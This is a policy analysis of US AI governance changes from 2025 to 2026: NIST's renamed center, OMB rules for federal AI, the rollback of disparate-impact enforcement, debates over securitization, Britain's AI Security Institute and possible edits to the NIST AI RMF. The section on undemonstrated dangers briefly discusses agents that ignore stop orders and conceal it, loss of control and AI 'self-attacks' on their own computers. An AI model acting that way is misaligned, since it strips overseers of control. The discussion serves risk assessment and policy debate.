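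In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025), Mason Kortz, a clinical instructor at Harvard Law School, argues that bias is a problem of accuracy before it is a political one. Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as Black, an example much like those Vance mocked in Paris. A study also found that image generators overwhelmingly drew doctors as white men, which misrepresents the American profession. Kortz attributes both errors to models that can't distinguish a group that really was all white and male from one that isn't. On his account, officials who object to the pictures of the founders also have a reason to want bias measured.

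The case is less convincing for false information. A tester can count a chatbot's false statements but will find it much harder to show what readers came to believe or did as a result. Alejandra Caraballo, also a clinical instructor at Harvard, warned that if agencies publish AI-written text and developers train new models on it, errors in the first models can pass into the next. If this happens often enough, the models' output can degrade, which researchers call model collapse.

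Environmental harm is easier to measure, but it isn't obvious that an AI testing office should measure it. The Bulletin reported allegations that Elon Musk's company xAI had run 35 gas turbines in South Memphis for more than a year without air quality permits. Initial assessments found negligible pollution, but experts criticized them for not testing for smog. An environmental regulator is better equipped to settle that dispute than a laboratory that tests language models. The critics' complaint is stronger against the White House than against the center, because the White House wants to cut environmental rules to speed up construction.

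### The March 2025 consortium agreement

NIST began changing its language three months before Lutnick renamed the institute. The change concerned the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of companies, universities and nonprofits that help NIST develop ways to test AI. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside organization share work.

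Will Knight reported in Wired on March 14, 2025, that NIST had sent members an updated agreement that no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of them. The earlier version had encouraged work on finding and fixing discrimination by gender, race, age or wealth. NIST had also dropped references to tracing the origin of digital content and labeling content made by AI. It had instead asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" for the sake of human flourishing and economic competitiveness, and had asked one working group for testing tools that would expand America's global position in AI.

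The detailed wording comes from Knight's account of the document, but two other sources are consistent with it. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, reported for the news service MLex in April 2025 that Trump's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, Republican Senator Ted Cruz said the old consortium had promoted AI "fairness". His complaint was about one of its members, the Future of Privacy Forum, whose work on bias he linked to diversity programs and a wider "safety" agenda. Cruz saw removing the word "fairness" as ending a federal subsidy for one side's politics, while critics thought NIST was abandoning work on a measurable defect.

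The new wording in the consortium's contract may have governed very little work in its first year. FedScoop reported in May 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium that month and expected its activities to "resume in earnest" in August.

NIST kept some of the disputed topics. It says that one of the six task groups it announced in 2026, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, will look for solutions to misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. But NIST will run the group with the intelligence agencies' research arm, and the group's goal is to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis. Its work might also help a voter or patient who receives a false statement from a language model, but NIST did not give that as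 a goal.

Outsiders will have trouble learning from members how much of the older work continues. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the amended agreement lets members describe the consortium publicly only in an approved paragraph about promoting "innovative and secure development and use of AI". They may repost NIST's announcements but must send outside articles to NIST for clearance. A member who thought NIST had neglected discrimination would need NIST's approval to publish an article saying so.

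### Rules for the government's own use of AI

The critics' case is weaker for the government's own AI systems. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued binding rules for these systems in memorandum M-24-10. The rules covered "rights-impacting" uses, such as deciding who gets a benefit, and "safety-impacting" uses, such as controlling a dam. On April 3, 2025, OMB replaced the memorandum with M-25-21, which merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI.

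Friedler and Selbst (2025) found in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* that the rules covered largely the same systems despite the new label. They identified the two biggest changes as the lower priority given to bias and equity and a more explicit focus on managing risk, but were more struck by the continuity. Friedler had contributed to the Biden memorandum, so she has some interest in finding that it lasted. But the two texts support her reading on the central requirement, because an agency must still stop using a high-impact system if it can't control the risks.

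| Subject | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Rights-impacting and safety-impacting | High-impact |
| Civil rights and privacy | Covered | Covered |
| Climate and environment | In the definition of safety-impacting AI | Not in the definition |
| Elections and many education uses | On the list of uses presumed to be covered | Removed from the list |
| Discrimination | Specific duty to monitor and mitigate it | General duty to assess and monitor effects, including on civil rights |
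| Human review and appeal | Required for adverse decisions | Required "when appropriate" |
| Notice of an adverse decision, and a way to opt out | Required, with exceptions | No separate requirement |
| Systems that fail the requirements | Agency must stop using them | Agency must stop using them |

Suppose an agency uses a model to flag suspicious claims for disability benefits. Under either memorandum, it has to test the model before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. The Biden memorandum also required it to look specifically for discrimination and to tell a claimant when the model had contributed to a refusal. Under the Trump memorandum, a claimant may still be able to appeal to a human, but might not know that a model was involved and so would be less likely to question its output.

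Much of this survived because Congress had required it. The AI in Government Act of 2020, which Trump signed, required OMB to issue guidance on federal AI and to address bias in it. As OMB director, Vought (2025) cited that act in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* when he told agencies to mitigate "any unlawful discrimination". No similar law requires the center to study discrimination, and its tasks don't include the subject.

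M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days to document that they were following the minimum practices, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. That deadline passed on April 3, 2026, so the duties were in force for the rest of the year. The Biden memorandum had set a deadline of December 1, 2024, 16 months earlier. An agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, so the passing of the deadline doesn't show how many systems comply. Outsiders can check compliance in the inventories of AI uses that agencies must publish each year.

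The memorandum doesn't regulate private companies. Its definition of high-impact AI mentions credit, housing, insurance and employment, as ML Strategies (2025) noted, but a bank or an employer that uses its own model is outside the rules. National security systems are also exempt.

### Whether other agencies fill the gap

A defender of the change can reply that the center was never the right body to protect people from discrimination. Civil rights and consumer laws apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. The EEOC can act against employers, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau against lenders, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) against deceptive companies. A standards laboratory with limited staff does not need to duplicate their work. The iTutorGroup settlement supports this view, because the EEOC won it without help from an AI safety institute.

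This reply is weak on discrimination that nobody intended. The legal doctrine of disparate impact covers practices that look neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and a model trained on past hires favors people who have never taken a break from work. It picks 200 men and 120 women for interviews without using anyone's sex. Under a disparate-impact claim, the women can rely on the difference in outcomes, and the employer must then show that unbroken employment matters for the job. If the law covered only intentional discrimination, the women would have to prove that someone meant to disadvantage them, which is hard when a model found the pattern by itself.

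On April 23, 2025, less than three weeks after OMB issued M-25-21, Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which ordered agencies to abandon this doctrine as far as the law allows. He argued that fear of such lawsuits stops employers from using legitimate hiring tests and pushes them to consider race. He wrote that the doctrine ends up "mandating, rather than proscribing, discrimination". The concern is reasonable, because an employer can reduce its legal risk by adjusting results until the groups match. But an employer can also look for a selection method that predicts performance equally well with a smaller gap between groups, and bias testing helps it find one.

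The order told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending investigations, lawsuits and court settlements that relied on the doctrine (Mayer Brown, 2025). In September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending disparate-impact charges by the end of the month. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove the doctrine from its lending-discrimination rules. On December 10 the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the law against discrimination in federally funded programs, according to its Federal Register notice. The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, did the same in April 2026, and the Transportation Department announced a matching rule in June. That month the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, also issued two opinions against the doctrine, according to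 de Kervor and Levine, lawyers who oppose the change.

Title VI shows how much can depend on federal enforcement. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* in 2001 that private citizens cannot sue under its disparate-impact rules, so only the government could enforce them. If a police department with federal funding buys a biased face recognition system, residents can still sue under Title VI over intentional discrimination, but they can no longer ask the Justice Department to act under it on unequal results alone.

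Federal enforcers retain some tools. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI. What's Next?* noted that the Justice Department may still infer discriminatory intent from data showing that outcomes differ by race. Workers can sue over disparate impact even if the EEOC will not, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. States can also act, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. But in his December 2025 order on state AI laws, Trump singled out Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination for criticism, so states that try to fill the gap may face federal opposition.

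The consumer protection record also supports this case. The Action Plan called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, and in December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. But the agency was still looking at AI, and in September 2025 it had demanded information from seven companies about the effects of companion chatbots on children.

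The laws the reply relies on are therefore still largely in place, but federal agencies have stopped pursuing much of the discrimination that AI is most likely to cause. The rest of the reply, that a standards body need not cover every harm, is correct as a principle of organization. But it doesn't explain NIST's choices very well, because the agency still works on many subjects besides catastrophic threats. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a study of how organizations manage the identities of AI systems, notes that the government was promoting standards for AI cybersecurity and AI agents while giving bias less attention.

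To show that a hiring model discriminates, private plaintiffs and state enforcers also need an accepted way to compare groups and decide whether a difference is larger than chance would produce. If NIST provides one, both sides in a lawsuit can use it. Otherwise, each side hires its own expert and argues over the method. NIST's voluntary guidance can also affect the outcome of a case more directly, because Texas offers legal protection to companies that follow the AI RMF. What NIST leaves out of the framework can therefore change what a company must do to defend itself.

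## The dispute among people worried about catastrophic risk

Many of the people most worried about AI fear an epidemic started with a chatbot's help, a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid, or an AI system that its operators can't stop. They had never looked to the center for help with biased hiring software, and Lutnick's list still included weapons and cyberattacks, so they lost less in June 2025 than civil rights lawyers did. They still disagreed among themselves about the change, and some thought security language made a disaster more likely.

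### The case for accepting the new name

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on technology policy, welcomed Lutnick's announcement. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie quotes him as saying that the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" reflected support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public. Carson took the center's focus on security vulnerabilities, model evaluation and the risks of American and foreign models as a sign that the administration saw innovation and security as inseparable. He said lawmakers still needed to give the center enough resources and authority.

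Carson takes the possibility of disaster seriously. When Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill on extreme AI risks, Carson praised it for addressing existential risk and said the work had to start "right now", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*.

His position also makes sense because the institute was at risk of closure, and losing one word from its name was a small concession if the testing continued. *Coalition of Over 60 Companies, Non-Profits Call on Congress to Formalize AISI*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a joint appeal to Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute by law. Congress did not do so, which left the new administration able to close it. Politicians had also begun to treat the name as negotiable. Late in 2024, Representative Obernolte introduced a bill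 to call the body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*), while a competing bill kept "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" (Future of Life Institute, 2024).

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht opposes the turn to security but explains why safety advocates might support it. He sees very little Republican appetite for regulating AI as a commercial technology, but possibly much more for making it safe and reliable as a strategic one. A senator who would never vote for an AI safety mandate might fund tests of whether a model can help someone make nerve gas, and the testers would do the same work under either description. In February 2026, Carson and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised a bill to write federal AI standards and testing into law, in statements published by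 the Office of Senator Todd Young (2026).

A measure that one country adopts for its own security can also protect others. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a government that fears AI-assisted biological weapons and makes developers limit what their models can do in biology. The government acts to protect its own citizens, but preventing someone from making a pathogen also protects people abroad. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that states first dismantled their biological weapons programs for national security and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention.

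Supporters also argue, though Carson did not in his statement, that dropping contested social topics protects the rest of the work. If an office rules on which claims count as misinformation, legislators who dislike its rulings may cut its whole budget, including the money for work on pathogens. Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, came close to this argument in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, where he said that the staff of his AI institute "are not politicians – nor should they be". The argument assumes that dropping those topics will satisfy the legislators, but they may instead conclude that pressure works and demand further cuts.

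Carson's argument is weakest on what "core mission" means. He mentioned vulnerabilities and evaluation but not loss of control, and he was judging an announcement, before the center had done anything under its new name. The center's survival also doesn't show that it is adequate. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* counts the center as progress but says the government's current capacity is insufficient for extreme threats. It proposes a much larger "CAISI+" with its own high-security computers.

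### Dangers that nobody can demonstrate in time

People who fear loss of control have a more basic objection, which concerns the instruction to concentrate on demonstrable risks. It combines points that several writers have made separately:

1. Some AI disasters could be irreversible, so a government can't wait for the first one and learn from it.
2. Loss of control over a very capable system could be such a disaster, and nobody may be able to demonstrate it convincingly beforehand.
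3. An office with orders to concentrate on demonstrable risks will do little about a risk it can't yet demonstrate.
4. Security work looks for a hostile person, and a system that goes wrong by itself has no such person behind it.
5. Therefore an office that works on demonstrable security risks will probably neglect loss of control until it is too late.

Lin and colleagues support the first premise when they describe theories that misaligned systems could do irreversible harm "if not adequately managed from early stages". Starting early matters because tests take time to develop. Suppose a reliable test for some dangerous tendency takes three years to build, and companies will release the first system with that tendency in two. An office that starts today will finish a year after the release, while one that waits for a demonstration won't start until the system is already in use.

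The second premise has support from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), which criticized a proposed federal framework for relying on measurements that do not exist. It wrote that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. But it made the same criticism about cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities. If "demonstrable" required an agreed test, the Commerce Department's own three examples would also be in doubt.

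Evidence about loss of control has also accumulated. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes an expert report commissioned by California's governor, which found growing evidence that models help novices with weapons and that concerns about loss of control are justified. Supporters of the change can therefore argue that the center will take up the subject as the evidence comes in. But testers can only study today's models. They can show that an agent ignores orders to stop, but they have to use judgment to predict whether a far more capable successor would do the same in a real company and conceal it.

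Engineers in other fields make such judgments before an accident happens. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped found the analysis of nuclear risk. He traced the possible causes of an accident and estimated how much harm would follow. He also proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Regulators could then reject a reactor design before it caused an accident.

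Starr's example supports acting before a disaster but doesn't show which disasters to plan for. Engineers can estimate how often a valve fails, but nobody has comparable figures for how often AI systems acquire the wrong aims. Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, call existential risks from AI "speculative". They want Starr's discipline applied to military systems that could kill people through ordinary errors.

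The fourth premise describes traditional security work accurately. Lin and colleagues analyze a security problem in terms of something valuable, an adversary who wants to harm or exploit it, and a weakness the adversary can use. Gideon Futerman saw the same focus on adversaries in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay on superintelligence by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity" in the essay. Aschenbrenner wrote that he worried most about China or another adversary stealing an advanced model. Futerman objected that this treated China as the threat, when the threat might be the AI itself.

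Security specialists have begun to widen their definition of AI security, however. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. They ranked the study of "AI self-attacks", in which an advanced system attacks the computers that run it, among the ten most cost-effective priorities. Some of the researchers disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, which gives them a commercial interest in a broad definition. But the broad definition also has a technical basis, because the same safeguard can protect against both attacks and mistakes. If an agent has permission to read a payroll file but not to change it, that limit works whether a hacker has taken over the agent or the agent has misunderstood its job.

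Such limits contain a faulty system but don't reveal why its training went wrong. A center staffed by security engineers could do good work on containment without studying the cause. The argument is a reason to expect neglect of research on the cause, but officials can prevent this by counting the AI system itself as a possible threat and by funding research before they have a finished test.

### Securitization and the race with China

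Other critics think the center may study the right dangers and still make them worse. They draw on the theory of *securitization*, which political scientists developed in the 1990s. Leaders securitize an issue when they persuade an audience that it threatens the survival of the state, or of something else worth protecting, and therefore justifies measures that normal politics would not allow. The threat need not be real. Futerman gives the example of a power plant near a border whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighboring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant, but it would consider bombing a launch site across the border if a missile fired from there killed five people.

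*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) stresses that the audience has to accept the claim. It cites export controls on chips, restrictions on Chinese investment and visa limits for Chinese researchers as examples of success in American AI policy.

Critics most fear a race. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that if governments treat advanced AI as the key to military advantage, they will spend more on it, take less care and find it harder to agree on limits. At the extreme, a country that saw a rival close to building a decisive system might attack the rival's data centers. Futerman relies on the late Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to rally states against threats to all humanity, including nuclear weapons, the ozone hole and global warming. Sears found that the attempts tended to fail when great powers put national survival first. In an abstract reprinted in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he warned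 that a national security frame "could even exacerbate existential threats to humanity".

Ten cases can't show that the language caused the failures. Intense rivalry between great powers may produce both the talk of national survival and the refusal to cooperate. The biological weapons case is also evidence against this link, since national self-interest came first there and a treaty followed.

American companies have cited security to argue for fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what they told the White House when it asked for advice on the AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that policies for "technological dynamism and open markets" best served economic and national security. The paper argues that once officials equate leadership in AI with national survival, they stop weighing a proposed rule's benefits and drawbacks and ask only whether it helps China.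 Vance and Kratsios reasoned similarly when they tied regulation to foreign competition.

Leicht is more concerned about secrecy. Once the government classifies what its most advanced systems can do, it can dismiss any outside expert for not having seen the real evidence. It can also keep its decisions from public scrutiny. He thinks the process is hard to reverse, because companies come to depend on defense contracts and the Pentagon defends its new budget. Khlaaf and Myers West worry about what the military will do with the technology. In their view, talk of a race with China persuades officials to accept AI systems that would fail established safety standards. They say such systems endanger civilians and soldiers and give an adversary new weaknesses to exploit.

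Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure this kind of language in 25 American documents and statements. They distinguish the language of threats, in which speakers name an enemy and call for exceptional measures, from the language of risks, in which speakers look for causes of harm and call for precautions. In Biden's 2023 order, about 20 percent of the passages they coded concerned regulation and under 2 percent concerned militarization. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, about 3 percent concerned regulation and 11 percent concerned militarization, and China came up 696 times. A commission on national security will write more about enemies than a president addressing the whole government. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suspect that politics also mattered and that Trump's first administration favored the language of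 threats, but they call the evidence inconclusive.

Lutnick's statement fits the theory only partly. He named foreign adversaries and promised American dominance, but relied on voluntary agreements and unclassified tests, which are not emergency measures. Leicht himself wrote in March 2025 that the United States did not seem to be securitizing AI very much yet. Trump had recently presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the European Union and China, gives another reason for caution. It finds that governments that all describe AI as a security problem still handle it differently, because each works through its existing institutions.

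### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain renamed its institute four months before the United States did. Kyle announced the new name in Munich on February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. According to Meyer (2025), the institute had previously studied weapons and the possible loss of control over superintelligent AI, with a partial focus on misinformation and bias.

The government's accounts of what would change were hard to reconcile. In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but the same release announced that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, in the written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always" had. If Meyer's description of the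 earlier remit is right, Kyle overstated the continuity. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, was alarmed.

In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the discarded subjects would go to his department's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on bias and discrimination, and to the department's work on AI assurance. Lutnick did not name another office for the subjects missing from his list.

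Kyle also kept loss of control among the institute's concerns. He told the Munich audience that its scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. In his letter he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves", that nobody yet knew their full extent, and that Britain could not afford to ignore them. A security institute can therefore take on a danger that has no human adversary and that nobody has fully demonstrated. However, the press release did not mention this danger. It covered weapons, hackers, fraud and child sexual abuse images, all of which involve a criminal or an enemy.

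Critics of securitization can find support in the same speech. Kyle announced a partnership with the defense ministry's science laboratory and a team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home office, the interior ministry. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country. Britain would share the results with allies, but he said "we can't discuss these results publicly". In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute saw the defense partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI, and warned that cyber vulnerabilities in these models could themselves threaten national security.

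MacKenzie reports that Carson responded that "the title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on". The institute is now part of the Cabinet Office. Its mission, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is to give governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a phrase that covers accidents and loss of control as well as attacks.

### Evidence that would favor each view

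If Carson is right, the center should have kept testing whether models can help people with weapons and cyberattacks, kept its agreements with developers, and had the staff and money to do the work well. A law giving it a permanent mission would be stronger evidence, because a new Commerce Secretary could not undo it alone. The bargain failed if the administration dropped the contested social topics and then cut the weapons testing too.

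The objection about undemonstrated dangers is stronger if federal documents mention loss of control only where a hostile actor is involved, or if the center took up the subject only after AI agents had caused incidents in 2026. It is weaker if the center was studying systems that resist their operators before those incidents, and if officials funded research on risks that no test could yet measure.

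Securitization is harder to detect, because some security work is justified on any view. Testing a Chinese model for hidden weaknesses protects its American users, so it is poor evidence of a race. The evidence would be stronger if officials cited China as the reason to abandon a precaution at home, if the center withheld findings of the kind it used to publish, or if decisions about civilian models moved to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. Published test results and talks with Beijing on shared dangers would be evidence against securitization.

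These outcomes can occur together. The center could continue testing for biological weapons, as Carson expected, while ignoring loss of control and keeping its most important results secret.

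## What removing three topics would change in the NIST framework

The White House gave its most specific instruction about wording to NIST. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended revising the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change", an instruction that NIST repeats on its website. The White House did not list the passages it wanted cut, so NIST has to decide whether to delete certain words or to stop advising organizations on those subjects, and the two choices would produce very different documents.

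### What there is to remove

If NIST takes the instruction literally, it has very little to change. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has observed that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. A search of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) confirms this and finds no mention of climate either. The counts below cover the main text and appendices but not words inside diagrams.

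| Topic | Exact term | Related words |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 0 | "disinformation" 0 |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | 2 (the full phrase, with "accessibility" added) | "diversity" 7, "diverse" 9, "equity" 4, "inclusion" 2 |
| Climate change | 0 | "environment" or "environmental" in the ecological sense 12, "planet" 8 |

The full diversity phrase appears in GOVERN 3, which covers how organizations staff their risk work, and in an appendix on people who might help design an AI system. The appendix lists experts in diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility alongside data engineers and product managers. Most of the other uses of "diverse" and "diversity" recommend teams with varied viewpoints. At least one is unrelated to demographics and describes the "diverse set of actors" involved in building and running an AI system.

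The environmental references are more scattered. NIST included the environment and the planet among the things AI can harm, listed environmental groups among the people worth consulting, and mentioned the energy that heavy computing uses. "Bias" appears more than 30 times, much more often than any of these, but it is not on the White House's list.

The framework probably leaves out misinformation because of its timing. NIST released it in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. NIST discussed accuracy at some length, but only in the sense of whether a system's results match the true values, such as whether a scanner finds the tumors that are there. It did not discuss the effects of convincing false text spreading among the public. In an appendix, it listed "the challenging risks related to generative AI" among the problems that earlier guidance could not handle.

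The instruction to remove two of the topics is odd because the framework doesn't mention them. EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump AI Action Plan* connects the instruction with a government-wide effort to eliminate policies and programs on the same three subjects, so the White House may have applied a standard list without checking it against the text. It may also have used the framework's name loosely, to include companion documents that mention misinformation. Or it may have meant "references" to cover any passage that touches on the subjects, whatever words NIST used, which would affect the most text.

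### Three entries under a narrow and a broad reading

NIST put the framework's practical advice into four tables, one for each function (govern, map, measure and manage). Each entry describes a result that an organization should achieve, such as keeping an inventory of its AI systems. The table below compares two hypothetical revisions of three entries. The narrow revision deletes the words the White House named, and the broad one deletes the underlying concern.

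| Entry | 2023 version | Narrow revision | Broad revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 3 | Give priority to workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility; have a diverse team inform decisions | New heading; ask for a team with varied disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds | Delete the heading and the advice on teams |
| MEASURE 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias and document the results | No change | Delete |
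| MEASURE 2.12 | Assess and document the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing models | No change | Delete |

GOVERN 3 would change on either reading. NIST can't just delete the phrase, because that would leave a heading about prioritizing "workforce processes" with no indication of which ones. The more detailed entry under it, GOVERN 3.1, lists five kinds of variety in a team: demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds. A narrow revision could drop demographics and keep the other four.

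NIST recommended mixed teams because they expose unspoken assumptions, which helps an organization notice problems. Suppose a company is building software that analyzes emergency calls and moves the urgent ones to the front. A nurse on the team might notice that it fails to flag callers who are choking and can't speak. A colleague who grew up speaking a regional dialect might notice that it misinterprets that dialect. After a narrow revision, NIST would still recommend including the nurse, but its guidance would offer less support for including the colleague, although the word "backgrounds" could cover her.

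A supporter of the change could answer that the company can find the dialect problem by testing the software on recordings, whoever is on the team. That is a good answer, but it depends on NIST keeping MEASURE 2.11, the entry in which it tells companies to run such tests.

Removing all of GOVERN 3 would also remove GOVERN 3.2, unless NIST moved it elsewhere. Under GOVERN 3.2, organizations are to define who is responsible for overseeing an AI system. This entry has no connection with diversity programs.

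MEASURE 2.11 contains none of the words the White House named, so a narrow revision would leave it unchanged. A broad revision would have to change much more than that entry. Fairness "with harmful bias managed" is one of the seven traits of a trustworthy AI system, and in the section on that trait NIST wrote that fairness includes "concerns for equality and equity". NIST also divided bias there into systemic, statistical and human-cognitive kinds, and noted that each can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent. A model that performs badly on older patients because its developer collected few of their records has a statistical bias, which an engineer would want to fix simply to make the model work better.

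NIST could also keep part of the subject, because fairness tests differ in what they ask for. Suppose a lender's model handles 100 applicants from each of two groups:

- In group A, 80 applicants would repay a loan and 20 would not. The model approves 72 of the 80 and 4 of the 20.
- In group B, 50 would repay and 50 would not. The model approves 35 of the first 50 and 10 of the second.

A test for *demographic parity* compares overall approval rates, which are 76 percent in group A and 45 percent in group B. A test for *equal opportunity* compares approval rates only among people who would repay, which are 90 percent in group A and 70 percent in group B. A test for *equalized odds* also compares approval rates among people who would not repay, which are 20 percent in both groups. The model fails all three tests.

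If the lender improves the model until it also approves 90 percent of the reliable borrowers in group B, it approves 45 of them instead of 35, so ten more people get loans they would repay. The model now passes the tests for equal opportunity and equalized odds. It still fails demographic parity, with approval rates of 76 percent against 55 percent, because the groups differ in how many people would repay.

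Trump objects that disparate-impact law pushes companies toward equal results. Someone who shares that objection has a reason to reject demographic parity, but much less reason to reject equal opportunity, since the original model was turning away good customers. NIST could therefore keep tests that compare error rates and drop those that compare results, but the Action Plan's wording gives no guidance on this.

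MEASURE 2.12 does not mention climate and would survive a narrow revision too. On a broad reading, NIST would lose its only entry on measuring the environmental effects of building and running models. That would be awkward for the administration's own plans. On the day the Action Plan was published, Trump also signed an order to speed up AI data center construction, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Officials planning power lines and water supplies for those buildings need to know how much electricity and water AI uses. NIST could keep figures on electricity and water use and leave out emissions, which would satisfy anyone whose objection is to climate policy.

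Thoroughly removing environmental concerns would also change what "safe" means. NIST took its definition from an international standard, under which a safe system does not endanger "human life, health, property, or the environment". If an AI controller at a chemical plant releases solvent into a river and kills the fish, that is a safety failure under the present definition. If "the environment" were removed, it might count as one only if the solvent also endangered people or property.

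The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) read the instruction broadly. It criticized removing the references to diversity and equity under the heading "Failing to Address Bias in AI Systems". The criticism is fair if NIST removes the concern about bias itself, or if diverse teams are the main way companies discover bias. It is too strong if NIST deletes only the words "diversity" and "equity", because the advice to test for bias doesn't use them.

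The law supports the narrow reading on this point. NIST's list of its statutory duties includes supporting guidelines "to test for bias in AI training data and applications". The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which called for the framework, also requires it to define aspects of trustworthiness, including fairness and bias. NIST could shorten its treatment of bias or move the detail to another publication, but Congress would have to change the act before NIST could drop the subject from the framework entirely.

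### Whether the instruction reaches the Generative AI Profile

The instruction would have much more effect on the Generative AI Profile, a companion to the framework. NIST published the Profile in July 2024 under the main title *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. Three of the Profile's twelve risks closely match the White House's topics: information integrity, harmful bias or homogenization, and environmental impacts. The other nine include help with weapons and cyberattacks. The word "misinformation" appears in the Profile at least six times.

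The Action Plan's literal wording weighs against including the Profile, because the White House named the AI RMF and the Profile is a separate publication with its own number. One reason to include it is that the instruction about misinformation has no effect if it applies only to the 2023 framework. NIST also described the Profile as an implementation of the framework for one technology, and NIST's versioning rules treat the framework and its companions as one generation. The Profile reprints many of the framework's entries word for word and attaches numbered advice to them. If NIST deleted MEASURE 2.11 from the framework, the five suggested actions under it in the Profile would refer to an entry that no longer existed.

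The administration could change the Profile without the Action Plan. NIST stated in the introduction that it wrote the Profile under Biden's Executive Order 14110, and in January 2025 Trump ordered a review of everything agencies had done under that order. Officials could revise or withdraw the Profile on that basis. They had not withdrawn it by April 2026, when NIST still had it online as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues), with an abstract that credited Biden's order.

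If NIST applies the instruction to the Profile, it could easily make a narrow revision to the section on information integrity. NIST used "misinformation" for false or misleading content that people produce or spread unintentionally, and "disinformation" for content meant to deceive. Because it spelled out both meanings, it could delete the word "misinformation" and keep the rest of the sentence.

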